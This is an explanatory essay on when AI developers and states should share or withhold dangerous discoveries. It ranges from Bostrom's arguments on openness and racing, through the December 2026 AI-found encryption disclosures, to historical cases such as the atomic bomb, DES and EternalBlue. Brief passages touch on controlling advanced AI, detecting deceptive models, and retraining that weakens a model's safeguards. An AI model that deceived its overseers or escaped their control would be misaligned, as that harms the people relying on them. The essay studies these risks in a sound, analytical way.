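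Bostrom's view of the long term is much less favourable. Developers of extremely advanced AI have to solve what he calls the control problem, which is how to make the system do what its designers intend. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more developers will be close to the front. In his example, a team needs six months to make an otherwise finished system safe. A team that is a year ahead can take those six months and still be first, but a team that is two months ahead can't if a less careful competitor keeps going.

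The same happens when a safety measure makes a system worse at its job. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead. As more developers get close to the front, it becomes more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom also gives long-term reasons for openness. Openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. It also lets outsiders take part, and they may be better at noticing dangers, because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities. And developers who expect to share the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to hurry.

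A developer might publish everything now and stop when its systems become dangerous. Bostrom thinks this could make sense, since anything published early would probably have spread by the final stage of AI development anyway. But a developer that can stop sharing at any time has not made a credible promise to share, so its rivals still have reason to hurry. OpenAI, for example, had openness "explicitly built into its brand identity", as Bostrom notes, but it now does not release the weights of its best models.

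How much the long-term danger matters depends partly on how much weight we give future generations. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want the benefits of advanced AI soon, especially if it could greatly extend lives. But if future generations count equally, avoiding a permanent disaster matters more than a few years' delay.

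Bostrom assesses different kinds of openness separately. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally favours openness about a developer's goals and how it governs itself. Openness about what systems can do has mixed effects, because it helps societies prepare but may also encourage competitors to race. A company could therefore publish a method for detecting a deceptive model and let outside researchers test its models under supervision, while keeping its training code secret.

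### Could releasing dangerous weights ever make sense?

Elon Musk argued in 2015, when he helped to found OpenAI, that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have overwhelming power. Bostrom quotes him but warns that a world with many independent powers is in danger if attack takes far fewer resources than defence, as it may with engineered microbes. He also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, since copies of the same model may all have the same flaw.

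In cybersecurity, the balance between attack and defence is less clear. The German Marshall Fund's April newsletter, *Mythos Cracks Digital Defenses*, left open whether tools for repairing flaws could improve as quickly as tools for exploiting them. If they could, publishing the weights might eventually help defenders more than attackers. But attackers could start exploiting flaws on the day of the release, while a hospital might need weeks to test and install a repair.

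A developer might instead argue that keeping its weights secret protects nobody because similar ones are already available. The experts' open letter comes close to this when it says that Kimi 2.7, an open Chinese model, could do the same code review that had made US officials worry about Fable. Even if that is true, two models that review code equally well may differ greatly in their ability to carry out a complete attack. The developer would have to compare them on the most dangerous tasks before relying on this argument.

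Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open up their models in tiers, and release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can keep the risks low enough. They warn against taking the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety. The evidence would also have to cover what happens after release, when other people retrain the model. They can weaken its safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the change.

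## Why might a state keep useful knowledge to itself?

Governments hold some warnings back even though sending them takes almost no money or effort. They may tell their own agencies first, then a few allies, and leave everyone else to find out later. They can do this without any ill will towards foreigners. In early December 2026, a series of alarming announcements about encryption raised the question of whether the United States was selectively disclosing discoveries made by AI.

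### How some people hear before others

Suppose an AI developer's model finds a flaw in a program that banks and ministries use worldwide. A few of the developer's researchers confirm that the flaw is real. The developer then tells its government, perhaps to get help judging the danger or to stay on good terms with officials who can restrict its models.

The officials' spies could now use the flaw to break into foreign ministries, or their cyber-defence staff could warn people to repair it. They couldn't fully do both, because every repair would close a way in. The United States has a standing procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which intelligence, military and civilian agencies decide whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for the government's own use.

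If the officials decide to warn people, they still have to choose whom to warn and how much to say. They might fix the government's own networks first, then brief the largest domestic companies, then an intelligence partner such as Britain. They might give some recipients full details of the flaw and only advise others to replace the program. Everyone else learns of the flaw when somebody attacks them, a journalist reports it, or the manufacturer releases a fix.

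AI mostly changes the first step of this process, finding the flaw. An agency that finds a flaw itself can decide whether to disclose it. If a company finds the flaw, the government can keep it secret only if the company doesn't publish it, so the government has a reason to work closely with companies whose models find flaws.

### Five motives for staying quiet

Intelligence agencies have the most obvious motive for secrecy, since they can use a security flaw for spying only until their targets repair it. A weakness in encryption is especially valuable because an agency that learns to break a cipher can also read messages it recorded years ago. Telling an ally about the flaw risks exposing it, because someone there may leak the secret or the ally may reveal it by suddenly rushing to replace its equipment.

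A government can also use a warning as a favour. If the United States knew of a flaw in the software that runs power grids, it could tell Poland this week and ask for Polish support in a trade dispute next week, without explicitly linking the two. There is no public evidence that the United States has traded a warning in this way. Warnings are also hard to bargain with, because they lose most of their value once a fix is public.

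The commercial motive for secrecy is to get a head start on competitors. A cloud provider that learns of a security flaw a month early can advertise itself as safe on the day its competitors start fixing it. A developer may also want to hide how its model found the flaw, since competitors could use the method to find many more.

Some officials stay quiet because they fear that a warning would help attackers. They can fear this and still care about foreign hospitals as much as domestic ones.

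The last motive is habit. Officials may be in serious trouble if they approve a warning that attackers then exploit, but they will rarely be blamed for an attack in Lisbon if they say nothing, because hardly anyone knows there was something to warn about. Information that arrives through classified channels also tends to stay classified until someone takes the trouble to release it, and an ally that receives it usually needs the sender's permission to pass it on.

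Outsiders will struggle to tell whether an agency withholds knowledge because it wants to keep spying or because it fears criminals, since in either case it can say that publication would help attackers.

### A flaw worth 10 points

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a government holds a software flaw worth 10 points to it as an intelligence tool. If it tells everyone, it loses the tool but prevents harm worth 6 points at home and 30 abroad. If it quietly repairs systems at home, it prevents harm worth 5 points there and keeps 8 points of the tool's value. The quiet repair prevents slightly less harm at home because officials can't reach every small clinic without making the flaw public. The tool loses some value because a few targets will notice the repair.

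Let *w* be the weight the government gives to harm abroad, where 1 means it counts harm to foreigners the same as harm to its own citizens and 0 means it ignores harm to foreigners.

| What the government does | Tool value it keeps | Harm it prevents at home | Harm it prevents abroad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody and repairs nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Repairs quietly at home | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
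| Tells everyone | 0 | 6 | 30 | 6 + 30*w* |

Telling everyone beats quiet repair only if 6 + 30*w* > 13, so *w* must exceed 7/30, or about 0.23. A government that cared about a foreigner a fifth as much as about one of its own citizens would therefore keep the flaw quiet. Few voters would call such a government monstrous, since they elect it largely to look after them, but people abroad would suffer harm worth 30 so that it could gain 7.

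The government could also tell only its allies, in private. Suppose this prevents harm worth 16 abroad. The tool would still work on targets outside the alliance, but the secret would be more likely to leak, so suppose the tool keeps 6 points of its value. With the 5 points from repairs at home, this option scores 11 + 16*w*. It beats quiet repair once *w* exceeds 0.125, so even a fairly selfish government might warn its allies. With this option available, telling everyone is best only if *w* exceeds about 0.36 (5/14). Having allies therefore makes the government more likely to warn at least some other countries, though less likely to warn them all.

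Spying also protects foreigners, for instance when it reveals a planned attack on an ally, but counting this benefit changes the result little. If the tool were worth another 4 points to people abroad after a quiet repair, the threshold between quiet repair and telling everyone would rise only from 0.23 to 0.27.

Better AI could lower the threshold for telling everyone. If a rival's model would probably find the same flaw within weeks, and the rival would then repair its own systems, the tool might be worth only 4 points after a quiet repair. Quiet repair would score 9, and telling everyone would score higher once *w* exceeded 0.1.

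In practice, officials have to guess all these numbers, and their guesses probably favor secrecy, because an agency can see what its own tools produce but may never hear about a hospital abroad that lost its patient records.

### The papers of 30 November

Encryption on the internet relies largely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A browser and a bank use such a problem to agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper can't work out. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve the problems behind two widely used methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Governments have therefore begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. The leading versions use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

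On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that unreleased Claude models had found. One describes a quantum algorithm for attacking some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack's significance is asymptotic, meaning it concerns what happens as keys grow. If engineers scaled up ML-KEM and ML-DSA in a certain way, the standards' security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

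At the sizes in use today, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The group estimated that it would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The group expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will ever threaten real systems, and it recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in a slower kind of lattice cryptography that gives attackers less structure to exploit.

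The way the news came out caused more trouble than the papers did. On the Friday before, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger deployed systems. On Sunday an Anthropic engineer linked to the review group's new website, which set off rumours of something much worse. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had an advance copy, told the public that bitcoin was safe. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people.

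### The discoveries nobody described

On Wednesday 2 December, two days after the papers appeared, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. A US official said these were separate from Anthropic's papers but declined to name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. The NSA collects foreign intelligence for the United States and also helps protect the country's most sensitive networks, so it has reasons both to keep a weakness secret and to get it repaired.

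The NSA called the discoveries, combined with existing worries about quantum computers, "a significant threat". On the same day, it joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director in saying that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026) notes that Reuters could not reconcile the two statements.

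The agencies' statements may be less contradictory than they sound. The NSA's warning was mainly for the operators of classified and military networks, whose information must stay secret for decades. The agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. So a weakness that nobody can exploit this year can be urgent for an embassy but pose little danger to someone paying a gas bill. This is an inference that the agencies have not confirmed.

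In its accompanying guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but it does not say that anyone has broken them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). For systems that can't yet move to post-quantum cryptography, it suggests larger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspected that the problem was in 256-bit elliptic curves, but no official has confirmed this.

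Late that night, eight American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) asked organisations to adopt the post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet." Prince also said that researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026).

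The New York Times reported, citing unnamed people, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography, with any further work going to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA had also spent months using AI to test encryption standards and was guarding the results. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that neither the agency nor the companies have publicly confirmed or denied the request, and that the story rests on a single outlet. However, *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) says the Financial Times reported the same request.

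Two people familiar with the disclosures also told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects many websites and online banks. Officials had not given that reassurance, and until the report, people without security clearance had been guessing whether their savings were safe. Bitcoin fell below $52,000 during the week.

### Who knew, and when

Anthropic gave its lattice results to several members of the review group on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The US government also received drafts, but the exact date is not public. Much less is known about who heard of the undisclosed discoveries.

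| Who learned | What they learned about | When |
|---|---|---|
| Several outside cryptographers | The lattice results | 16 November |
| The US government | The lattice results | Before 30 November |
| The US government | The undisclosed discoveries | Before 2 December, and probably weeks before if the reported request to the companies is real |
| Cloudflare | "Something" that its chief executive could not describe | By the night of 2 December |
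| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | At least one undisclosed discovery | By 3 December |
| Other allied governments | Unknown | Unknown |

All eight companies signed the appeal, but this does not prove each knew the details. Prince says only that Cloudflare received a briefing, and does not say who gave it.

Britain is the only ally that has publicly confirmed hearing about the discovery through government channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. When journalists asked who had made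 the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred them to the NSA.

It is not publicly known whether the United States told the other three members of the Five Eyes, or whether it told Germany, Japan or any EU body. Their silence doesn't show that they weren't told, because governments may not be free to mention what they learn through classified channels. It is also unclear whether Britain heard weeks or only hours before the public. Either way, Britain found out because the United States chose to tell it, much as the British AI Security Institute's early access to models had depended on US approval.

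This is not enough to show that the United States practised selective disclosure. The US government published its advice to everyone at once, and a Swiss bank can adopt the post-quantum standards as freely as an American one. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the discoveries to read anyone's messages. But some organisations know more than others, and outsiders can't tell whether the briefings were based on defenders' needs or American interests.

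### The case for delay

Publishing a flaw early can help attackers, as with the infusion pumps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers need 10 days to turn a published flaw into a working attack, while defenders need 60 days to repair their systems. Attackers also have a 0.5% chance each day of independently finding the flaw and a way to use it. If the company publishes at once, attackers have 50 days to strike, compared with an average of only about eight if it waits until defenders have quietly made their repairs.

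Secrecy helps much less when the repair takes years, as it does with encryption. The United States gives its agencies until the end of 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the rest. If the repair in the example took four years (1,460 days), immediate publication would give attackers 1,450 days to exploit the flaw. Secrecy would still give them about 1,260, because they would probably find the flaw on their own long before the repair was done. Publication would be better if it led defenders to finish even seven months sooner.

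Governments can often do better than disclosing everything or nothing by issuing the warning and withholding the method. People can switch to safer encryption without learning how to break the old kind. Cloudflare, for example, has moved its target for completing the switch from 2029 to the end of 2027. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to the NCSC, and people whose devices update automatically will get more of it.

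Deciding how specific to make the warning is hard. If the NSA named the weak algorithms, a ministry with thousands of old devices would know which to replace first. But a rival government could use its own models to attack the same algorithms, and knowing that an attack exists would save it from searching in the wrong places. This is a good reason to keep the names secret for a while, but it gets weaker as rival models improve, and Chinese developers may be only months behind.

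Waiting to tell a ministry that its encryption is weak also does harm that later repairs can't undo. New encryption won't protect messages that an intelligence agency has already recorded, and each month the ministry keeps using the weak method adds more messages that someone could read later.

### Telling a justified delay from a selfish one

Outsiders can't see an official's motives, so they have to judge a delay by how the government handles it. A justified delay has a time limit, gives defenders equal warning and is open to outside review.

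Officials should set the time limit when the delay begins, based on how long they expect the repair to take. They may need to extend it if the repair turns out to be harder than expected, but they should have to give a reason for each extension. Otherwise a month's delay can become permanent because nobody gets round to ending it.

Equal warning still allows the manufacturer to hear about a flaw first, because it has to write the repair. The order in which people are told should depend on the work they have to do. If two power companies run the same equipment and can both keep a secret, the American one should not hear three months before the Brazilian one.

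The reviewer should know the secret and gain nothing from keeping it. This rules out the NSA and makes the NCSC an imperfect choice, because it belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Legislators with access to classified information could do the job. Hours before Anthropic published its papers, two House Democrats asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. They wanted to know whether advanced models could break encryption and what agencies needed to protect themselves. They could also use the briefing to ask who else had received a warning.

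Two of Anthropic's disclosures come fairly close to meeting the test. Earlier in 2026, one of its researchers and the Mythos Preview model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and announced it on NIST's public mailing list when it released the results in July.

| | HAWK attack | Lattice papers | Undisclosed discoveries |
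|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a time limit? | The delay ended within weeks | The delay ended two weeks after reviewers got the results | None is public |
| Did defenders get equal warning? | The designers heard first, then everyone | Reviewers and the US government heard first, then everyone | Everyone got general advice, but some got briefings |
| Did outsiders review it? | Anthropic consulted academics | A group of 21 cryptographers assessed the results | Britain called the discovery valid, but nobody independent is known to have reviewed the secrecy |

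The comparison is a little unfair to the NSA. Neither of Anthropic's disclosures threatened a system in use, so the company risked little by publishing. It also gave the US government advance copies both times, and no public account mentions another government receiving them. If one of those attacks had worked against real systems, the US government would have known about it before the German and Japanese governments did.

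Some evidence also suggests that the fear of helping attackers is sincere. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Unlike a state, OpenAI has no spies who would lose a tool if such a breakthrough were published, though it does have a reputation to protect.

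The NSA's reported request would make the test harder to apply. A small team is less likely to leak, but if it needs the agency's agreement to publish, a time limit has little effect unless it also binds the agency.

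## What happened when earlier technologies were shared or withheld?

Outsiders can't yet judge the secrecy around the encryption discoveries of 2026, because most of the evidence is still secret. Older cases are easier to judge because archives have opened, the people involved have told their stories, and outsiders can compare what officials expected with what happened.

### Britain and the American bomb

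Britain was at first ahead in work on the atomic bomb. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely powerful bomb, and by September 1941 Britain had become the first state to decide to build one. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British thought they were ahead in the science and showed no enthusiasm, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

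A year later, Britain needed the Americans more than they needed Britain. It could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The American project had grown enormously, and the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists in. The two governments settled this in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. They pooled their work and promised that neither would tell other countries about it or use the bomb without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep collaborating after the war, but Roosevelt never told anyone in his own government.

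The US Congress ended the partnership in August 1946. Its *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) banned exchanges with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category of "restricted data", which covered weapons, the production of bomb material and nuclear power. Anyone who passed on such data to help a foreign nation faced up to 20 years in prison, or death if they also intended to injure the United States. The law made no exception for the country that had helped to build the bomb. While Congress debated the bill, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened those who wanted tighter secrecy.

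Britain secretly began its own atomic weapons programme in January 1947. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. In 1948 the United States offered Britain some technical information, and in return got more uranium and an end to Britain's veto over the bomb's use. This limited exchange collapsed in February 1950, when the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

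Britain tested an atomic bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. The refusal had not stopped Britain, although it probably made the work slower and more expensive. The engineer Leonard Owen thought the refusal had helped because it "made us work and think for ourselves", as the UK Defence Journal quotes him. But the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen device only a month later, so the type of bomb Britain had built was already becoming outdated.

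The ban was also less complete than it looked. *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain* (Ball, 1995) describes plans that equipped the Royal Air Force with American nuclear weapons between 1955 and 1958. American personnel kept custody of the bombs on British bases. Britain could plan to use them but could not study their design or use them without American agreement. In this respect, the arrangement resembled hosted access to AI. Ball concludes that the British nuclear force was becoming subordinate to the American one.

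Full sharing resumed in 1958. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which frightened American leaders, and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress changed the law so that the president could share weapons data with an ally, but only one that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", a condition that remains in the U.S. Code section *International cooperation*. In practice, an ally had to build a bomb on its own before the United States would help it build a better one, so Britain qualified but France, which had not yet tested a bomb, did not.

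The Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958 is an example of narrow sharing. The amended text, reprinted in Butler's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004), lets the United States and United Kingdom exchange weapon designs and nuclear material. It forbids either from transferring a complete weapon, relaxing security standards, or passing on what it receives to a third country without the other's permission. The two governments have amended the agreement ten times, and in 2024 they removed a clause that made part of it expire every ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The sharing has lasted almost seventy years, far longer than the earlier refusal to share.

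Supporters of the 1946 Act could still point to Fuchs. He was on the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, where he learned most of what he gave Moscow. His information was a large part of the reason the Soviet Union could test a bomb as early as 1949, so sharing with an ally did help to arm a rival. But the leak happened before Congress passed the Act, and Americans at Los Alamos spied for Moscow too. Better vetting during the war would have done more good than refusing to share with Britain afterwards.

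### The reactor that Canada gave India

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which countries with nuclear technology would help others use it for electricity, medicine and research. The recipients would promise not to make weapons. Several proposals for AI would similarly offer states a share of the benefits if they avoid the dangerous uses.

Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, later called CIRUS, modelled on a reactor that made plutonium for American weapons. DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a critical account of Canada's reactor sales, says Canada paid $9.5 million of the roughly $17 million cost as foreign aid. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run.

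India promised to use the Canadian reactor and the American heavy water for peaceful purposes only. But nobody inspected the reactor, because international safeguards did not exist when Canada supplied it, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The governments had also not agreed on what "peaceful" meant. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not accept a nuclear explosion as a peaceful use of the plutonium, whatever the explosion was for. *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a declassified American diplomatic cable by Schneider, describes this warning and the original terms.

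On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. It had extracted the plutonium from the spent fuel of a reactor supplied by Canada, which made India the first country to build a bomb from materials imported for peaceful purposes, according to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986). Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* reports that the test surprised Washington, partly because Nixon's policymakers had given India's programme a fairly low priority and the intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of a test. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India but could not take back the reactor, which went on to produce much of the plutonium in India's weapons stockpile.

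Scholars who have compared many countries disagree about whether peaceful nuclear help usually leads to bombs. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, finds that even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, makes states more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them. Miller (2017), in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely than other countries to pursue or acquire weapons. He accepts that such programmes give a state more technical ability, but argues that they also expose it to foreign intelligence and the threat of sanctions.

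The two findings are partly compatible, because Fuhrmann studied many kinds of foreign help and Miller studied energy programmes. India's research reactor fits Fuhrmann's subject better. Miller's argument also depends on suppliers watching closely and being ready to act, and in 1974 they did neither in time.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to CIRUS is a shipment of chips or a set of model weights. The supplier gives up control on delivery and then relies on a promise, as Meta did with the licence that banned military use of its Llama models. A supplier that hosts the model and provides only remote access can still cut that access off, which Canada could not do with the reactor.

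### A secret attack on ciphers

In the early 1970s the US government wanted a standard cipher for banks and other businesses, and IBM designed the one that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. In 1974 IBM's researchers discovered what is now called differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers of this type, but the NSA already knew about it.

An attacker takes two messages that differ in a chosen way, has both encrypted with the same secret key, and compares the results. If the cipher is weak, some differences between the two outputs turn up more often than they would by chance. With enough pairs, the attacker can use this pattern to work out parts of the key.

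IBM strengthened the DES cipher against differential cryptanalysis and, at the NSA's request, kept its reasons for the design secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained twenty years later that publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and so reduced the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two researchers in Israel, discovered the attack independently and published it around 1990. Using it against the full version of DES required about 2^47 messages chosen by the attacker, far too many to be practical. They were surprised that DES resisted the attack so much better than other ciphers did, and Coppersmith later explained why.

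People who used DES benefited from the secret without knowing it, but everyone who designed a cipher without IBM's or the NSA's help was worse off. In 1987 engineers at NTT, a Japanese telephone company, published a fast cipher called FEAL, and the new technique easily broke its early versions. Japan was a close American ally, and its engineers had built a product with a type of weakness the NSA had understood for more than a decade.

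The secrecy also damaged trust. Because IBM would not explain some of its design choices, many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had planted a back door. They were wrong about those choices, and the NSA had in fact protected the public against an attack that almost nobody knew about. But they had some reason to be suspicious, because the agency had also persuaded IBM to accept a short key. This left the public more exposed to the well-known attack of trying one key after another. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key this way in 56 hours.

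In both this case and the warnings of December 2026, the agency recommended stronger encryption without revealing the attack. The secret of the 1970s lasted about sixteen years, but few people outside governments worked on ciphers then, and they had no AI systems to search for attacks. A similar secret would probably last much less time today.

### EternalBlue and the British hospitals

The NSA also found a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that lets computers share files. It built a tool called EternalBlue, which could use the flaw to take over a computer across a network, and reportedly kept it for more than five years. Former officials said it produced a lot of valuable intelligence.

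Then somebody stole it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in August 2016, and the agency warned Microsoft. What followed took less than two months:

- On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a repair.
- On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locked people's files and demanded payment.

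WannaCry reached about 150 countries in a few days. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of the 236 National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Some hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere. The health service identified nearly 7,000 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. The government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. NotPetya followed in June and used the same stolen tool.

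The NSA and the hospitals share the blame for the damage. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft from the NSA to someone stealing the American military's missiles. But the hospitals had 59 days to install the repair before the attack, and many had not. Some were still running old versions of Windows. Even if the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, some hospitals would still have been unprotected in 2017.

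Five more years would have left far fewer machines open to attack, though, because people gradually replace old computers and install updates. The attackers would also have had to build their own tool. The NSA could argue that the intelligence was worth the risk, but Britain, its closest partner, suffered part of the damage. There is no public evidence that anyone asked the hospitals' managers whether they wanted to take that risk.

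EternalBlue is the closest of these cases to AI, because a thief could also copy a model's weights and use them against the owner's allies. But Microsoft could make EternalBlue steadily less useful by fixing the flaw it exploited. No similar fix exists for a stolen general-purpose model, because it can keep looking for new flaws.

### Who got the COVID-19 vaccines first

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, which let companies in several countries start designing vaccines within days. But the vaccines went to countries that could pay early or had their own factories.

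By April 2021, health workers had given more than 700 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine worldwide. Low-income countries had received about 0.2% of them, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). Later counts by Our World in Data show that the gap closed slowly.

| Date | People with at least one dose, high-income countries | People with at least one dose, low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
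| Mid-2021 | About half | About 1% |
| End of 2021 | About three-quarters | 8–9% |
| Mid-2022 | Just under 80% | About 18% |
| Late 2023 | About 80% | About a third |

COVAX, a programme to supply poorer countries with Covid-19 vaccines, planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half. It depended heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped most exports in the spring of 2021 when infections there rose sharply. Rich countries had ordered enough to vaccinate their populations several times over. Friendly democracies also withheld doses from one another. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of about 250,000 doses to Australia, with the European Commission's approval, because the EU was short of vaccines and Australia had few cases.

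Many people died because poorer countries had to wait for COVID-19 vaccines. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that if every country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021, vaccination would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, still uses this history to argue for new rules. Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026) reports his complaint that too many countries had to wait while others got much more than they needed.

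Early hoarding caused only some of the gap. By 2022 doses were no longer scarce, but many poor countries lacked the refrigerators, staff and money to deliver them, and fewer people wanted them once the worst waves had passed. These problems don't excuse the hoarding, because a year's delay can destroy most of a vaccine's benefit if the wave passes before it arrives.

Publishing a formula does not always enable others to make the product. In October 2020 the American company Moderna said it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. Hardly anyone could copy its vaccine, though, because that took specialised equipment and experience that the patents did not supply. In early 2022 scientists in South Africa reproduced the vaccine from public information without Moderna's help, but only in small quantities. A country that learns the formula of an AI-discovered antibiotic may face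 the same problem if the drug is hard to make.

### Indonesia keeps its viruses

In 2007 a poorer country, Indonesia, refused to share. For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to the WHO's laboratories for free, and companies used them to make vaccines. Indonesia, which had many human cases of the deadly H5N1 bird flu, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had provided. It stopped sending samples because it expected to be unable to afford the vaccine, or to get any in a pandemic.

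The refusal was dangerous because the WHO's laboratories could no longer properly track how the virus was changing in one of the countries it hit hardest, where a new strain that spread easily between people might have started. Indonesia put its own citizens at risk along with everyone else's, but it had found something that rich countries needed.

After four years of negotiation, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries agreed to share virus samples quickly. Vaccine makers that receive the samples sign contracts in which they can promise, for example, to give the WHO at least 10% of the vaccine they make in a pandemic or to reserve that much at an affordable price. Companies also pay half the laboratory network's running costs each year. These terms bind the companies before a pandemic begins, when nobody knows which countries will be desperate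 for vaccine. The terms have not yet been tested in an influenza pandemic.

Governments are now negotiating a similar bargain for other diseases. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but left the hardest part, sharing pathogens and the products developed from them, for an annex. Participating companies would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce in a pandemic (Gazeta News, *Pandemias*, 2026). Countries cannot ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

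The main dispute is over whether manufacturers must sign binding contracts before they get pathogen data. Most developing countries want this requirement, but the European Union opposes what its negotiator calls a "transactional approach", according to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Indonesia, speaking for an alliance of developing countries, replied that "there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to." The African countries also want regional centres to keep control of the data, so that a company would have to sign an agreement with one of the centres as well as a contract with the WHO.

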